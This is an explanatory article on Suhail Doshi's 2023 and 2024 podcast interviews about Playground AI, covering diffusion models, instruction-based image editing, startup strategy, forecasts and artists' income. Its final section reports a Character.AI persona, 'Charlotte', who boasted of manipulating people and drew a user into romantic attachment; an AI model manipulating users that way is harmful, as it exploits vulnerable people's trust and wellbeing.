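# Suhail Doshi's two interviews on The Cognitive Revolution, 2023 and 2024

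## The two interviews and the people in them

Suhail Doshi is a software entrepreneur and the founder of Playground AI, which makes tools for generating and editing images. He has given two interviews on *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about artificial intelligence hosted by Nathan Labenz. The first, *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, was the show's first episode. It came out on 3 February 2023 and runs 83 minutes. The second, which Metacast lists as *The Pixel Revolution Part 2 with Suhail Doshi, Founder of Playground AI*, came out on 26 January 2024 and runs 77 minutes.

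Most of the 2023 conversation is about running a young AI company: how Doshi came to the field, what Playground meant to build, how a small team keeps up with research, and what might protect such a company from competitors. It also covers some artists' hostility to image generators, and ends with Doshi wondering whether his son's best friends will be AI characters. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, which Doshi expected any day.

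More of the 2024 conversation is about the technology. Its chapters cover whether image models had reached "GPT-2 level" (a comparison with OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was promising but far from dependable), what models that read images are good for, why training data for vision is scarce, and whether software can reconstruct a picture from a person's thoughts. The last thirteen minutes or so cover rules for generative AI, sharing revenue with artists as music streaming does with musicians, and the minimum standards that companies building products on AI should meet. No chapter of the first interview is about rules.

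### Mixpanel and Mighty

Doshi's first company was Mixpanel, which he started in 2009 and ran as chief executive. It sells software that shows businesses how people use their products. Doshi recalled in *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, a Latent Space podcast interview from the end of 2023, that the idea came from an internship at a company whose staff were doing that kind of analysis themselves. That interview gives the fullest account of his career.

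Doshi had some early experience with machine learning at Mixpanel. Around 2015 or 2016, a team of four or five people there built features that predicted which users would abandon a product and which would convert, and that flagged anomalies such as a jump in traffic from one region. The features mostly used logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the deep-learning boom, and Doshi said the work never seemed groundbreaking. In the same period he took fast.ai's online deep-learning courses, and he returned to them more than once.

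His next company, Mighty, made a web browser that ran in a data centre and streamed its picture to the user's machine. Doshi had noticed that most of the programs people use now run inside a browser, and he hoped that moving the browser to a data centre would amount to a new kind of computer that its owner never had to upgrade.

The obstacle was JavaScript, the language of web applications. It runs largely on a single thread, one operation after another, so adding processors does little to speed it up. Only a faster processor core would help, but Doshi saw progress there levelling off, and just a few manufacturers could change that. He thought Mighty could still have become a business selling to large firms, possibly a lucrative one. But it would not have been the new computer, so he gave it up.

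AI models do not have this problem, since their arithmetic splits into huge numbers of operations that run at the same time. Doshi told Latent Space that his interest in AI was therefore partly a continuation of Mighty, because computing would still move to the data centre, but inside a model. This account may be partly hindsight, since the route he actually took was more haphazard.

It began when Doshi, looking for something to build while his team finished other work, decided that Mighty's browser should be better at predicting where its user wanted to go. He found that Chrome's address bar relied on little more than if-then rules. By June 2022 he was retaking the fast.ai course, and Mighty was talking to OpenAI about using its large language model, GPT-3, to make address-bar predictions fast enough to keep up with typing. In the 2023 interview he also described experiments with using GPT-3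 to summarise web pages. Neither project involved images, but the conversations with OpenAI gave him a close view of the field in the months when image generation took off.

### Diffusion models and the releases of 2021 and 2022

The image generators that attracted Doshi are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

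Training starts with an ordinary picture. The software mixes random noise into it in a known proportion, and a neural network has to estimate the noise. Write x₀ for the original picture, ε for the noise, and a for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. In the standard formulation the network receives

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

and returns an estimate of ε. When a is close to 1 the picture is nearly clean, and when a is close to 0 almost nothing of it remains. Over a very large number of pictures, and across the whole range of a, training adjusts the network so that the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise shrinks.

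To generate a picture, the software reverses this process. It starts with pure noise, gets the network's estimate, removes part of that noise, and repeats, usually for tens of steps. At each step the network also takes in the user's text, called the prompt, which steers the estimates towards pictures that fit it. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can produce many different pictures, some much better than others.

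The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of the 2023 interview, Doshi describes them as "encoded numbers that represent the model". The first public version of Stable Diffusion had about a billion of them, in a file of roughly four gigabytes. A person needs the file to run or modify the model, and without it can use the model only on its owner's terms.

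Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. People often call a model with open weights "open source", which can mislead because the training data and code may stay private and the licence may forbid some uses, as Stable Diffusion's did.

The hosts open the 2023 episode with a short history of how the field got there. It has four steps:

- **DALL-E**, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, produced pictures from written descriptions. It was not yet a diffusion model. It built an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and OpenAI kept it in-house.
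- **CLIP**, which OpenAI presented at the same time, measures how well a caption and a picture match. OpenAI did publish CLIP's weights, and hobbyists soon used them to steer other image generators towards a text.
- **DALL-E 2** arrived in April 2022. It used diffusion, and its pictures were far more convincing, but people could reach it only through OpenAI.
- **Stable Diffusion** came out four months later with open weights.

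Doshi called DALL-E 2 the first big viral moment for generative AI. Swyx, one of the two Latent Space hosts, replied that it had not made much of an impression on him and that Stable Diffusion was the larger event. Swyx's choice is more useful to someone wondering what company to start, because DALL-E 2 showed what image models could do, but Stable Diffusion gave one to people who had not trained it.

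### From Mighty to Playground

Before August 2022, a startup that wanted to offer image generation of this quality had to train its own model from scratch. It could not build on DALL-E 2, which OpenAI offered only through its own web page until it opened the model to developers that November. Doshi put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, and finding researchers who knew how to do it was probably harder than finding the money. Open weights removed both obstacles, because a few engineers could download the model, run it on their own machines, alter it, and spend their effort on the product around it.

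Doshi remembers making the choice methodically. He sat up one night and listed the kinds of AI company that existed: those that hosted models for other developers, those that helped with training, and those that tracked experiments. He thought he would be good at experiment tracking, since it resembled Mixpanel, but ruled it out because it would bore him. OpenAI's test page for GPT-3 held his attention. It consisted of a text box and a few settings, and everything in the field seemed to look like that. He wrote "prompt?" in his notes and tried to work out a proper interface for each kind of output. He chose graphics because a visual tool could grow into something much richer than a text box.

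Doshi said Stable Diffusion had arrived as code and nobody was building an interface for it. That is slightly overstated, since Latent Space's introduction to the same interview lists a web interface that people could run on their own computers, a search engine for generated images and several hosted demonstrations. But none of these was a graphics editor, which is what Doshi had in mind.

Doshi was still worried about OpenAI. He asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Aditya Ramesh, one of the creators of DALL-E 2, whether they planned to build a real product around the model, and offered to do something else if they did. After a few conversations, he learned that OpenAI would concentrate on language. The open weights had made Playground feasible, and he was willing to try it once he knew OpenAI's priorities. Doshi is the only source for both parts of this account, which he gave more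 than a year later, but the dates fit. In the 2023 interview he said that Playground was four or five months old, which puts its start within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release.

Many of Mighty's staff lost their jobs when the company changed direction. Doshi compared the company to a band that had changed its music and now had too many drummers, and said he needed the room for AI researchers. He was still learning about AI himself, so he found mentors in the field who helped him when he got stuck, in exchange for what he knew about startups.

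By the second interview, Playground had raised $40 million and trained its own model. Doshi's view of the field had changed less. In *Democratizing the Future of AI in Image Generation with Suhail Doshi*, which the venture firm Initialized published in September 2024, he presented Playground as a design tool for logos, T-shirts and social media posts. The topics again included underinvestment in AI for images, which had been his reason for choosing graphics.

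### The hosts

Labenz came to the podcast from a business similar to Doshi's. He founded Waymark, which makes video software for people with no training in video, and he told its story in the show's second episode, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*. Waymark had spent years making its tool easier to use. Customers agreed that it was easy but said they had no idea what to put in a video. Better design could not fix that problem, but GPT-3 could at least suggest a script.

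Labenz, then chief executive, responded by stopping almost everything else at the company for six months, including board meetings, while the team worked out what to do with AI. Neglecting the rest of the business eventually caused problems, and he handed his role to a colleague who had been running operations and product. He then turned to AI full time. He had been reading about AI, including arguments about its dangers, since around 2007.

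One of his slogans from those months was "AI beats UI", meaning that a capable model does more for users than a polished interface. Doshi took nearly the opposite approach, choosing graphics because of the interface he could build there. But both men thought a bare text box served people badly, and Doshi said in the 2023 interview that he hoped prompts would matter less and less.

Erik Torenberg co-hosted the first interview. He is the less technical of the two hosts, and in the second episode he mostly encourages Labenz to talk. He modelled the show partly on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that mixes news with debate about what it means. The Cognitive Revolution's page for the January 2024 interview lists Labenz as the only host. Torenberg later joined the venture capital firm a16z, where he and Labenz discussed whether AI progress had stalled (*Is AI Slowing Down?*, Labenz and Torenberg,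 2025).

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Evolution of the Revolution*, published as the show entered its second year, Labenz called himself an "AI scout", someone who tries to understand developments from every angle so that others can make better decisions. He said that for now he would focus more on what is happening than on what anyone should do about it. He also guessed that one heavily researched episode on Mamba, a new type of model, had taught listeners as much as ten interviews with startup chief executives. Doshi's two appearances are interviews of the latter kind. The show has since grown, and Pod Engine's *The Cognitive Revolution*, a directory entry from December 2026, lists 405 episodes and names Prakash Narayanan as Labenz's co-host.

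### The state of the transcripts

A full transcript of the 2023 interview is public, but it puts the name "Nathan Labenz" on everything either host said. The error doesn't affect Doshi's own words. Torenberg was certainly in the conversation, because Doshi addresses him as Erik at one point. Sometimes the content identifies the speaker, as when a host explains how Waymark uses a model called BLIP to match a customer's photographs to a script, which can only be Labenz. But either man could have asked a later question about which AI companies a venture capitalist should back, and the only safe attribution for remarks like that is "the hosts".

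The timings are also approximate. The Cognitive Revolution's chapter list puts the discussion of AI religion at 1:23:20, about three minutes later than the transcript does.

The public record of the 2024 interview consists of a short description and a timed list of chapters. Metacast advertises transcripts in its app but publishes none on the episode's page. Pod Engine offers paying customers transcripts of 330 episodes but doesn't say whether this one is included. The chapter titles are good evidence of what Labenz and Doshi discussed, but they don't show how Doshi answered. This matters most for the closing part of the conversation, which includes a chapter titled "What should the rules for generative AI be?"

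## February 2023: building image models in a fast-moving field

When the hosts asked what Playground would look like in two years, Doshi first criticized the existing product, calling it "kind of a toy". Users typed some words, got an image they could barely adjust, and tried again. He compared this to opening a loot box, a video-game prize whose contents the player can't choose. He wanted a proper creative tool for people who have taste but never learned Photoshop. For example, he wanted users to be able to add a necklace to a picture of a woman without changing anything else.

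Doshi's long-term plan was to build a model that could "create, edit, and understand pixels". He imagined putting Torenberg into a scene from *The Matrix* in a red trench coat, then telling the model to turn the coat black and move the gun from his right hand to his left. For understanding, he imagined a model that could summarise what happened in thirty seconds of video. He made up a name for this kind of model on the spot, a "large language image model". He expected Playground to have "maybe a GPT-2 for pixels" by the end of 2023. GPT-2 was unreliable, so this was a modest forecast about quality, though the scope was ambitious for a company a few months old.

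Doshi also agreed with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that prompts are to a degree a bug. People were writing whole paragraphs to get excellent pictures, and they found the right words by trial and error. Software designers have long talked about "what you see is what you get", and Doshi wanted "what you think is what you get". In practice, text would be one of many controls, alongside sliders, knobs and a shared canvas like the one in Figma, a design program in which several people can work at once.

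Doshi also wanted image models to produce legible text. Most models at the time garbled letters, though he had seen promising results from DeepFloyd, which people at Stability AI had not yet released. He hoped to go further and let users describe a typeface that did not exist, such as a curly, neon red one, and have the model create it.

### Latent space

Prompted by the phrase "what you think is what you get", one of the hosts asked Doshi how he pictured latent space, the compressed numerical form in which many image models represent pictures. Doshi compared it to a JPEG file, which throws away some of a picture to save space. He said image models compress because nobody has unlimited computing power or time.

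He then tried some arithmetic aloud. An image 512 pixels wide and 512 high has three colour values per pixel. For the compressed version he suggested a grid of 64 by 64 with a hundred numbers at each point, and admitted that he hadn't done the sum. The sum is easy to finish, and Stable Diffusion's real figures can go beside it:

| | Shape | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 512 × 512 × 3 | 786,432 |
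| Doshi's improvised example | 64 × 64 × 100 | 409,600 |
| Stable Diffusion | 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 |

His example would roughly halve the data. Stable Diffusion works with 48 times fewer values than the image contains, so he was right that the data shrinks but greatly understated how much. The model card that DeepInfra hosts for an early version of Stable Diffusion confirms the shape of the compressed data.

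The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A network called an encoder shrinks the picture, the diffusion model removes noise from the small version, and a decoder turns the result back into a full-size image. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which holds 192 values, into four numbers. This works because most of the data in a digital picture describes detail that viewers hardly notice. A diffusion model working on raw pixels has to process all of that detail.

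Rombach and colleagues tested how far the compression could go. Models that shrank each side of the picture by a factor of two or less learned slowly. A factor of 32 lost too much detail, and factors between 4 and 16 worked well. The researchers also warned that the decoder could limit performance on tasks that need accuracy down to the pixel. The subtle editing Doshi wanted often needs that accuracy.

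The host asked how a change as small as a new seed could make him love one picture and hate another from the same prompt. Doshi answered that the space has a very large number of dimensions. That is true, but the main reason is that changing the seed is a large change. The seed is the number from which the software generates its starting noise, and even neighbouring seeds give unrelated noise. In Stable Diffusion, the noise consists of 16,384 random values, and any two independent draws lie about √(2 × 16,384), or 181, units apart, so the noise from seeds 1 and 2 differs about as much as the noise from seeds 1 and 1,000,000.

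Doshi's other illustration was a user who wants a tiger in the style of Van Gogh. He pictured an arrow pushing the tiger towards the region where the Van Gogh paintings are. That is a reasonable way to imagine how a prompt steers a model, but it fits the space used by CLIP, the model that matches captions to images, rather than the space of Stable Diffusion's compressed images. CLIP arranges captions and images by meaning, so Van Goghs sit near one another. Stable Diffusion's compressed images keep the layout of the original, so two tigers in different poses can be far apart. People call both "latent space", which probably explains the host's complaint that everyone seems to have a different mental model of it.

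### InstructPix2Pix, from Thursday to Monday

Instruction-based editing means changing an existing image by describing the change in words, such as telling a model to turn a coat black. In November 2022, *InstructPix2Pix*, by Brooks, Holynski and Efros at Berkeley, described a model that could do this in seconds. A 2024 survey, *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*, credits *InstructPix2Pix* as the first study to learn editing from human instructions.

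Playground's staff met every week to read papers together, and they had read this one. They planned to train a similar model themselves because they didn't know when, or whether, the researchers would publish the weights. The researchers published them on a Thursday, about two weeks before the interview. Playground's staff tried the model, saw how good it was and dropped everything else. They promised to ship whatever they had by 2 p.m. on Monday, worked through Sunday and launched an editing feature on Monday. Doshi said they had also customised the model to improve on the original.

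The researchers' main difficulty had been data. To learn editing, a model needs many examples that each contain a picture, an instruction, and the same picture after the edit. Nobody had a large collection of those, so Brooks and colleagues manufactured one:

1. They took 700 real image captions and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each by hand. One of their illustrations starts with a photograph of a girl riding a horse, adds the instruction "have her ride a dragon", and ends with a caption in which she does.
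2. They trained GPT-3 further on those 700 examples, and it produced 454,445 more.
3. Stable Diffusion drew a picture for each caption. Left alone, it tends to draw two completely different girls, so the researchers used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which makes the two pictures share part of the model's internal processing and so come out alike. The right amount of sharing varies from edit to edit. They therefore made a hundred pairs per example with random amounts, and used CLIP to keep pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same way as the captions.
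4. They trained the editor on the result. It started from Stable Diffusion's weights, with extra inputs for the original picture, and received the instruction where a caption would normally go.

The finished editor has two dials. Write e for the network's estimate of the noise, with a dash for an input that the software leaves out. At each step the editor uses

e(–, –) + s₁ · [e(picture, –) − e(–, –)] + s₂ · [e(picture, instruction) − e(picture, –)]

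The first bracket isolates what the original picture contributes, and the second isolates what the instruction adds. s₁ and s₂ are the kind of sliders Doshi had in mind. Raising s₁ keeps the result closer to the original, and raising s₂ makes the edit stronger. The researchers usually got the best results with s₁ between 1 and 1.5 and s₂ between 5 and 10, but they found it worth adjusting both for each image.

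The editor was good at changing styles, materials, seasons and backgrounds, and at replacing one object with another. It struggled with counting and with instructions about position, such as swapping two things. It could easily handle the black coat Doshi imagined for his *Matrix* scene, but it often failed at requests like his other edit, moving the gun to the other hand.

Because the model's weights were open, Playground got a feature in four days that it had expected to build itself, and paid nothing for the model. But every competitor could download the same file on the same Thursday, and any work Playground had already put into its own version lost most of its value. Doshi said the general fear was spending a couple of months training a model and then watching someone give one away.

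Doshi responded by betting on some projects that he thought nobody else was working on, and otherwise being ready to abandon plans quickly. These two habits conflict. Sam Altman had told him that AI research takes ten times longer than building a web app, and Doshi accepted that researchers need some freedom to explore. But the longer a project runs, the more likely somebody else is to publish the result first.

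### What might last

If anyone can download the model, a company needs some other advantage. Doshi's main candidate was a loop in which a decent product attracts users, their behaviour yields training data that nobody else has, and that data makes it easier to build better models, which improve the product. He thought the companies that went through this loop fastest would be among the biggest in the world, and that ChatGPT was already doing it at a scale that would be hard to match.

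The loop explains why Playground gave users 1,000 free images a day, when some competitors offered a hundred a month. Doshi said he had learned at Mixpanel that charging by usage is a mistake when usage doesn't track value, and a user may need fifty images to get one good one. He chose 1,000 because it had been the ninetieth percentile of daily use before there was a limit, and he put the average user at 45 to 50 a day. These figures are consistent only if "average" means the typical user, because if a tenth of users made at least 1,000 images a day, the mean was at least 100.

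All this was expensive, and demand had no obvious limit. When Playground fixed a bottleneck that slowed its custom filters, users immediately made twice as many images. Doshi was counting on the company's own hardware. Mighty had left it with a couple of million dollars' worth of machines and good relations with suppliers, and he was about to order a couple of hundred more graphics processors. Owning them would keep costs down and let Playground tune everything from the chip to the product, though he wouldn't have advised a new startup to begin that way.

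Playground had many user ratings of images as good, neutral or bad, but their usefulness was limited because some people gave top marks to everything they made. One of the hosts suggested showing users two images and asking which was better. Doshi liked the idea but said he needed to clean up the ratings he had and didn't yet need more.

InstructPix2Pix also counts against this argument, though nobody raised it in the interview. Three academics with no product or users generated the training data they needed from 700 handwritten examples. Private data on user behaviour is worth less if a rival can generate a substitute. It still has some value because, as Brooks and colleagues acknowledged, their editor could be no better than the models that produced its training data.

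Doshi made a broader case for private data when the hosts asked what a venture capitalist should look for. He expected AI companies to have used up most of the public internet by the end of 2023, while data inside mobile apps and other closed systems kept growing. He thought such data might protect a company for many years, if not a decade. He was unimpressed by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrow task, unless it used data that nobody else had, because the next general model could often do the same task without fine-tuning.

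He was also sceptical of some companies that build foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Less generously, he said, they were "making APIs in search of a problem". OpenAI could work that way because it had the money to run ten expensive experiments at once. Playground would start with a product and work down to a foundation model.

Doshi had changed his mind about whether the models themselves would become commodities. He used to think they would all converge, but doing research had shown him how hard it was, and he now thought people with a shallow knowledge of the field were underestimating the difficulty. He guessed that each generation might become a commodity after about two years while the newest kept its value, much as with computer processors. Customers want the best model available because their competitors will be using it.

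### Combining what already exists

Labenz was less interested in which company would win. He described the field as islands of impressive ability that had developed in parallel, with hardly anyone connecting them. (The speaker must be Labenz, since he goes on to discuss his own work at Waymark.) He fully expected more breakthroughs, but thought that combining existing abilities would drive a great deal of change over the next few years even without them.

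Doshi agreed and compared it to the web of the 2000s, when hobbyists combined Google Maps with Flickr photographs and Yelp reviews. He expected thousands of experiments, most of them short-lived. InstructPix2Pix is good evidence for Labenz's view, because it got a new ability out of GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, neither of which could edit a picture on instruction. It also shows that combining models can take research, since the Berkeley group had to solve the problem of matching pictures and then train a new model rather than just connect two services.

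### How the forecasts turned out

Doshi was right about instruction-based editing. By 2025 it was a mass-market feature, most visibly in Google's Nano Banana, which lets people edit a picture through conversation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Google’s Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*, two of the model's leads, Nicole Brichtova and Hansa Srinivasan, said it had been surprisingly hard to keep the rest of a picture unchanged during an edit. Brichtova thought the model did not yet fully serve professionals, who might need gesture-based control over every pixel.

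Long prompts have lasted longer than Doshi hoped. Brichtova said that many Nano Banana prompts ran to about a hundred words and that people copied and pasted them. She wanted to get past this, and thought chat was becoming a limiting way to work with pictures. Her view is close to the one Doshi held in 2023, even though she has far greater resources, so his diagnosis has held up well.

Image models took until about 2026 to render text well. Brichtova said Nano Banana's text rendering was not yet as good as the team wanted. In June 2026, Norouzi, Moore and Li (2026) were still discussing text and layout as a challenge in *AI, Design, and the Power of Open Models*. By September, Rebules (2026) reported in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that gibberish lettering was becoming uncommon in the best models. Thirteen production professionals had compared the models for Everypixel, which sells image generation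 itself. These reports don't show whether models can invent a typeface on request, which is harder than spelling correctly.

The "GPT-2 for pixels" is hard to assess because nobody defined it, and in January 2024 Doshi and Labenz were still discussing whether image models had reached that level. The larger idea of one model that creates, edits and understands has held up well, but Google got there from the opposite direction, starting with the foundation model and working towards the product. Nano Banana belongs to the Gemini family of general models, and users can give it a drawing of a geometry problem and get back a drawing of the solution.

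Labenz's forecast also looks accurate. Rebules found professionals using one model for quick exploration, another for controlled edits and a third for finishing, and Brichtova described creative workers moving between four tools for language, images, video and music. But there were many breakthroughs after 2023, so Labenz's claim that combining models would have been enough without them was never tested.

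Doshi's two-year guess was too long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of major open-weight language models. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind. The leading one in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. These figures may understate the gap, since *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which is still less than half of Doshi's guess.

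He was closer to right about the models of his own time. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about sixteen months after OpenAI released it. They matched GPT-4o that December, about seven months after its release.

The other half of his guess, that the newest model would keep its value, has held. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most capable model, while open models make a task cheap once they can do it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model slightly behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, with the gap resetting at every release. A company at the frontier therefore has a few months to charge a premium before it must produce something better.

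All of those measurements concern language models, and the evidence on image models is patchier. In September 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home graphics card. Its developers say it beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on their own tests (Martindale, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, 2026). But on the Arena image ranking, which is based on blind votes by users, the highest Chinese entry in late November was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in eleventh place (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026), so any Alibaba model on the list ranked lower.

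The chip maker NVIDIA published image-model weights the same month. Its complete system beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on several tests, including two of text in images, and lost on two others, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). The weights are only one component of that system, and the licence limits them to non-commercial research and evaluation. Qwen-Image-2.1 also requires a separate licence for commercial use (gen-ai.news, 2026). A startup in Playground's position could not simply download either model and sell it.

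Doshi's loop, in which users supply data, may matter more in future. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull clearly ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. This is still a prediction, and such training would favour whichever company has the most users, which was Doshi's worry about ChatGPT.

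## February 2023: artists, attachment to AI and the risks discussed

In October 2022, when Playground was about a month old, Doshi posted some images he had made and wrote that he believed AI art was art. He didn't expect anyone to object. People on Twitter and Reddit were angry for about a week, and he received insults and death threats. He didn't find the Reddit thread until a month later because the people posting there had blanked out his name.

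That autumn, days after the Korean comic artist Kim Jung Gi died, a developer known as 5you released an image generator that imitated his style. 5you told Nieman Lab that illustrators and fans of Kim had sent death threats.

Doshi based his claim on the people who used Playground. They felt like artists, some had started signing their pictures, and the best of them made images that nobody else could work out how to reproduce. In the interview he called his critics "the art community", then corrected this to the non-AI art community because his users belonged to the art community too.

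Doshi was defensive at first, but he later became curious and spoke with critics who were willing to talk. He didn't think either side would persuade the other, but he came to believe that most of the anger came from people who felt threatened. They loved their work, some could barely make a living from it, and new software seemed to make it obsolete. He thought people in technology missed this because programmers enjoy automating things.

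That was a fair description of many critics, but it left out the complaint about consent, which someone can make without fearing for their own job. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) quotes an illustrator who tried early versions of image generators and stopped after learning that the developers had used artists' work without permission.

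Doshi suggested to one critic that people who can draw might gain an advantage by adding AI to their workflow. Few professionals seem to have wanted to do so. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, and 85% said they never used generative AI in their work. One scientific illustrator said art directors blacklist anyone caught using it, so following Doshi's advice could end a career in some fields. Doshi accepted that some people love drawing with a pencil and would get no pleasure from software.

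### The music analogy

One of the hosts predicted that the best artists would become more valuable, people who weren't artists would gain new abilities, and some middling artists would earn less. The host asked Doshi how he would change that forecast.

Doshi, who produces music, answered with a history of how people make it. Making music once meant learning an instrument. Then the drum machine, which was cheaper, let people build a track from a short loop, which led to hip hop. Later, audio software let people use the sounds of a whole orchestra on a computer, along with sounds that no instrument could make, and artists such as Skrillex built careers on those new sounds. People still played guitars in bands. He expected images to go the same way, with older styles surviving alongside "the Skrillex in pixels", something nobody could yet picture.

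Doshi's history of the drum machine is a good argument against the idea that image generators will end art. But the host had asked about money, and Doshi never returned to that. Hip hop can be a wonderful result of the drum machine even if session drummers lost half their bookings, and Doshi didn't say whether they did.

His comparison with concerts is more relevant. People still pay to see musicians whose recordings they can stream, even though the sound is worse live, because they value the occasion and the human touch. Some artists benefit from a similar preference. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, and others described conventions that ban AI art from their stalls. This helps artists who sell directly to the public, but a company that needs a picture for an advertisement mostly wants the file. Another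 illustrator in the survey found publishers strict about AI and advertisers much less so.

### What happened to artists' income

The best test of the host's forecast comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared occupations that new AI tools could plausibly replace, such as graphic design, with ones they mostly couldn't, such as administrative work, before and after the tools came out. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their summary for Brookings, reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing jobs exposed to AI got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less on the site. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had an effect of the same size on freelancers whose work was exposed to them.

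The researchers had data for only six to eight months after each release. For the image tools, that period ended around the start of 2023, so the losses had probably begun before the interview. They were still growing when the data ended.

The host was right that some artists would lose income but probably wrong about which ones. Within an occupation, the freelancers with the best records lost the most contracts and earnings. The researchers suggest that AI let weaker freelancers produce work nearly as good as the best freelancers' work, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a reputation. The claim about the best artists could still hold, because a highly rated designer on Upwork sells commissioned work by the piece and may have little in common with a famous painter.

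In broader statistics, Makridis finds little sign that AI had reduced American artists' earnings overall by 2024 (*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*). Between 2017 and 2024, pay followed similar trends in artistic occupations with high and low exposure to AI. But Makridis measured exposure by the share of tasks that language models could help with. Composers scored 0.70 and dancers 0.04. These scores are sensible for language models, but they are a poor guide to which artists compete with image generators.

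Surveys of illustrators give much worse results, and also much more varied ones:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | 54% said AI had reduced their income, 43% were neutral |
| Association of Illustrators | 549 illustrators in the UK | 46% had lost work because a client used AI |
| Freelance League of Japan | Manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers | About 12% had lost income to AI in the past year |

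The British figure comes from Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, and the Japanese one from The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The figures must differ partly because of who chose to answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace attracts people with strong complaints. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, which appears to be the invitation to the British survey, told illustrators that the association would use their answers in campaigning. These surveys show that losses are common among illustrators, but they don't reliably measure how common.

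Artists can also lose an audience before they lose income. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied creators on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who didn't adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch of a major image generator, illustrations got fewer bookmarks, and illustrators posted less. Those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut back the most.

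Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next, and the generator was bad at that. This protection has probably weakened now that image models can change one thing in a picture without changing the rest.

### "A tiger by Greg Rutkowski"

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style and has illustrated games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. By September 2022, his name was a more popular prompt than Picasso's, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). In the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, he later said that people had used his name more than 400,000 times without his consent. He also worried that AI pictures would become so common online that he could no longer find his own work there.

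Doshi brought Rutkowski up himself. He expected "that whole thing" to go away, because better tools would let people make distinctive pictures instead of typing "a tiger by Greg Rutkowski" and getting what anyone else could.

The reasoning is weak because the finer control that helps users move away from Rutkowski's style also helps them copy it closely. Later in the interview, Doshi said he wanted users to be able to apply a style they loved to their own pictures. Playground's popular custom filters relied on DreamBooth, a method for teaching an existing model a new subject or look from a few examples.

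Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then built a generator for Rutkowski's style. Stability AI could do little about this, because once a model's weights are public, anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can train it further. Better tools therefore did not make the artists' complaint obsolete, and the copying was hard to stop because of the same open weights that made Playground possible.

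### Obsession, AI friends and an AI god

Doshi was more worried about how image generators might affect the people who enjoyed them. More and more users were reaching the free daily limit, and some told him that making pictures cured their anxiety. He was uneasy about encouraging that level of obsession and said, "I almost want to keep it limited." In the same answer, he said Playground might have to raise the limit and that paying customers already got twice as much. He had no settled view, and his business benefited from heavy use.

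The hosts thought virtual friends would be the more urgent problem in the short term. One of them mentioned the founder of Replika, a companion app, who had earlier built a primitive chatbot for a bank. A woman in a small Russian town told the founder that nobody else cared for her the way the chatbot did. Doshi responded with an idea for a new product. He said people would soon be able to talk to any picture, even one of a cool-looking chair, and he was excited to see someone try it.

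Earlier in the conversation, a host had described a man who understood language models and thought he was safe from falling for a chatbot. On Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to, the man asked for an AI designed to provide the ultimate girlfriend experience. He began to fall in love and found arguments for why she was real, but eventually pulled himself out. The host was almost certainly Labenz, who read the man's whole account aloud nearly two years later in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mind Hacked by AI*.

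The original, *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* (2023), is a post by Blaked on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. It makes the escape sound less secure than the host did. Blaked was depressed and had just left a relationship. He talked to the character, Charlotte, for hours without a break, and planned to work on a model with a better memory so that she could remember him. His attachment ended when he restarted the conversation and got a very different Charlotte, who boasted about manipulating people. He put his escape down to luck.

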